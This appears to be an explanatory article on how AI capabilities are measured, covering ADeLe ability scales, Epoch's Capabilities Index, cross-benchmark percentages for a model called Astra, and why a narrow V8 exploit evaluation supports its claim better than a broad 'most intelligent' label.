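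Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and says the method works on unfamiliar tasks. The 88% looks like a misreading of the paper, where 0.88 is GPT-4o's figure on this measure for familiar tasks, not a percentage of correct predictions. For new benchmarks, the figure was 0.83 for GPT-4o and only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that reasons before answering.

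So the scales support modest predictions about questions from new sources, which a benchmark average can't do. These predictions are based on dimensions that people can read and dispute. The *ADELE technical blog* states the assumption that a moderate set of abilities underlies the wide variety of tasks, in animals and people as well as machines. If a new kind of task needs an ability that isn't among the 18, the predictions should get worse.

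The scales also need questions that models get wrong. The battery contains few good questions at level 5 or above, and o1 already answered 84% of the battery's questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues plan to add higher levels, which the method would need before it could distinguish the leading models of late 2026.

### One number for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach and reduces a model's results to a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows this formula:

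Score = *σ*(*α*_*b* × (*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If *α* is 1, a model with a capability of 2 should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1, and 27% on one with a difficulty of 3.

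A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare an old model with a new one even if no benchmark has scores for both.

Epoch AI scales its capability index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These values are arbitrary, so the scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. The index helps predict results that were not part of its formula or its data. The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Index scores accounted for 85% of the variation in these estimates (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark.

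The ranking also stays fairly similar when the benchmarks change. *Messier* (2026) reports a similar scale from a different collection of tests, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. If capabilities follow bell curves, the two scales put about 18% of pairs of models in opposite orders. Most of these pairs are probably models of similar strength, which are often the ones buyers most want to compare.

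The formula implies that a more capable model will outscore a less capable one on every benchmark, apart from random error, but real models don't always follow this pattern. According to OpenAI, Astra outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of mathematics problems (97.6% to 87.8%) but scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test (57.2% to 65.0%). No pair of capability numbers can reproduce both results. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted at repairing software and worse on a test involving images.

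The choice of benchmarks affects the index too. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves about doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

Even if this common factor mainly reflects general progress in building models, it is reasonable evidence that next year's models will beat this year's on a typical new benchmark, but much weaker evidence about which of two current models will do better at a particular job.

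### Three percentages for one model

Astra's 2026 results vary widely across benchmarks. OpenAI reports that it scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In Anthropic's November results, Astra scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its professional tests, measures how well a model automates work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid for. Its score is the share of projects on which judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's.

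A percentage depends on how hard the tasks are as well as on how good the model is, so Astra's scores don't show that it is almost perfect at mathematics and a fifth as good as a freelancer. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a single value of *C* can produce 98%, 41% and 21% on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The low scores could reflect harder tasks, real weaknesses or both, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

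A perfect score on FrontierMath means getting every answer right, while on the Remote Labor Index it means equalling or beating a professional on every project, which another professional probably couldn't do. If two freelancers were equally good and judges rarely called a tie, each would match or beat the other only about half the time. On that assumption, it is more natural to compare Astra's 21% with a score near 50% than with 100%.

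The similarity between Fable 5.2's 41.3% on freelance work and Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is a coincidence. Comparing the two models on the same test is more informative. Fable produced acceptable freelance work about twice as often as Astra, which matters to someone who wants such work done, if the two models had comparable tools and settings.

### A software flaw and general intelligence

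Some evaluations test a much narrower ability, such as exploiting a certain class of software flaw. OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. A model succeeded if it used the flaw to run code of its own choosing. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%.

OpenAI's announcement also calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The two claims differ greatly in how much they leave unspecified.

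| Open term | "Astra can exploit recent flaws in V8" | "Astra is the most intelligent model" |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion of success | The model's own code runs | Correct answers, finished work, few moves, or something else |
| Environment class and weighting | 20 flaws from 13 versions of Chrome | Any mixture of mathematics, office work, games and conversation |
| Priors and experience | Flaws recent enough that training is less likely to have covered them | Training may count for the model, against it, or not at all |
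| System | A stated limit of 300 turns | Any harness, with or without tools and safeguards |

The narrow test also has defects. Some of the flaws may not allow a full attack, so a score of 100% may be impossible. The limit on turns also cut off many of Sol's attempts, and Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. This reduces Astra's lead from about seven times Sol's score to a little over three times. But OpenAI could identify these problems and describe their effect because it had specified the test closely. The score also supports the claim fairly directly, since the tasks are examples of what the claim is about.

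Even a slightly broader claim depends on the open terms again. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of building attacks from known flaws, so it has no single success rate. A security team may not need one, because each test shows that Astra can build some working attacks, which is enough to justify safeguards.

Benchmark scores also support some general comparisons. In OpenAI's table, Astra outscores Sol on every capability test with results for both, so it ranks higher however those tests are weighted. OpenAI chose which tests to list, but they range from chemistry to computer use. The same table doesn't support calling Astra the most intelligent model. It includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and Astra's score of 61.2 is below Fable 5.1's 65.7 and Claude Opus 5's 63.1.
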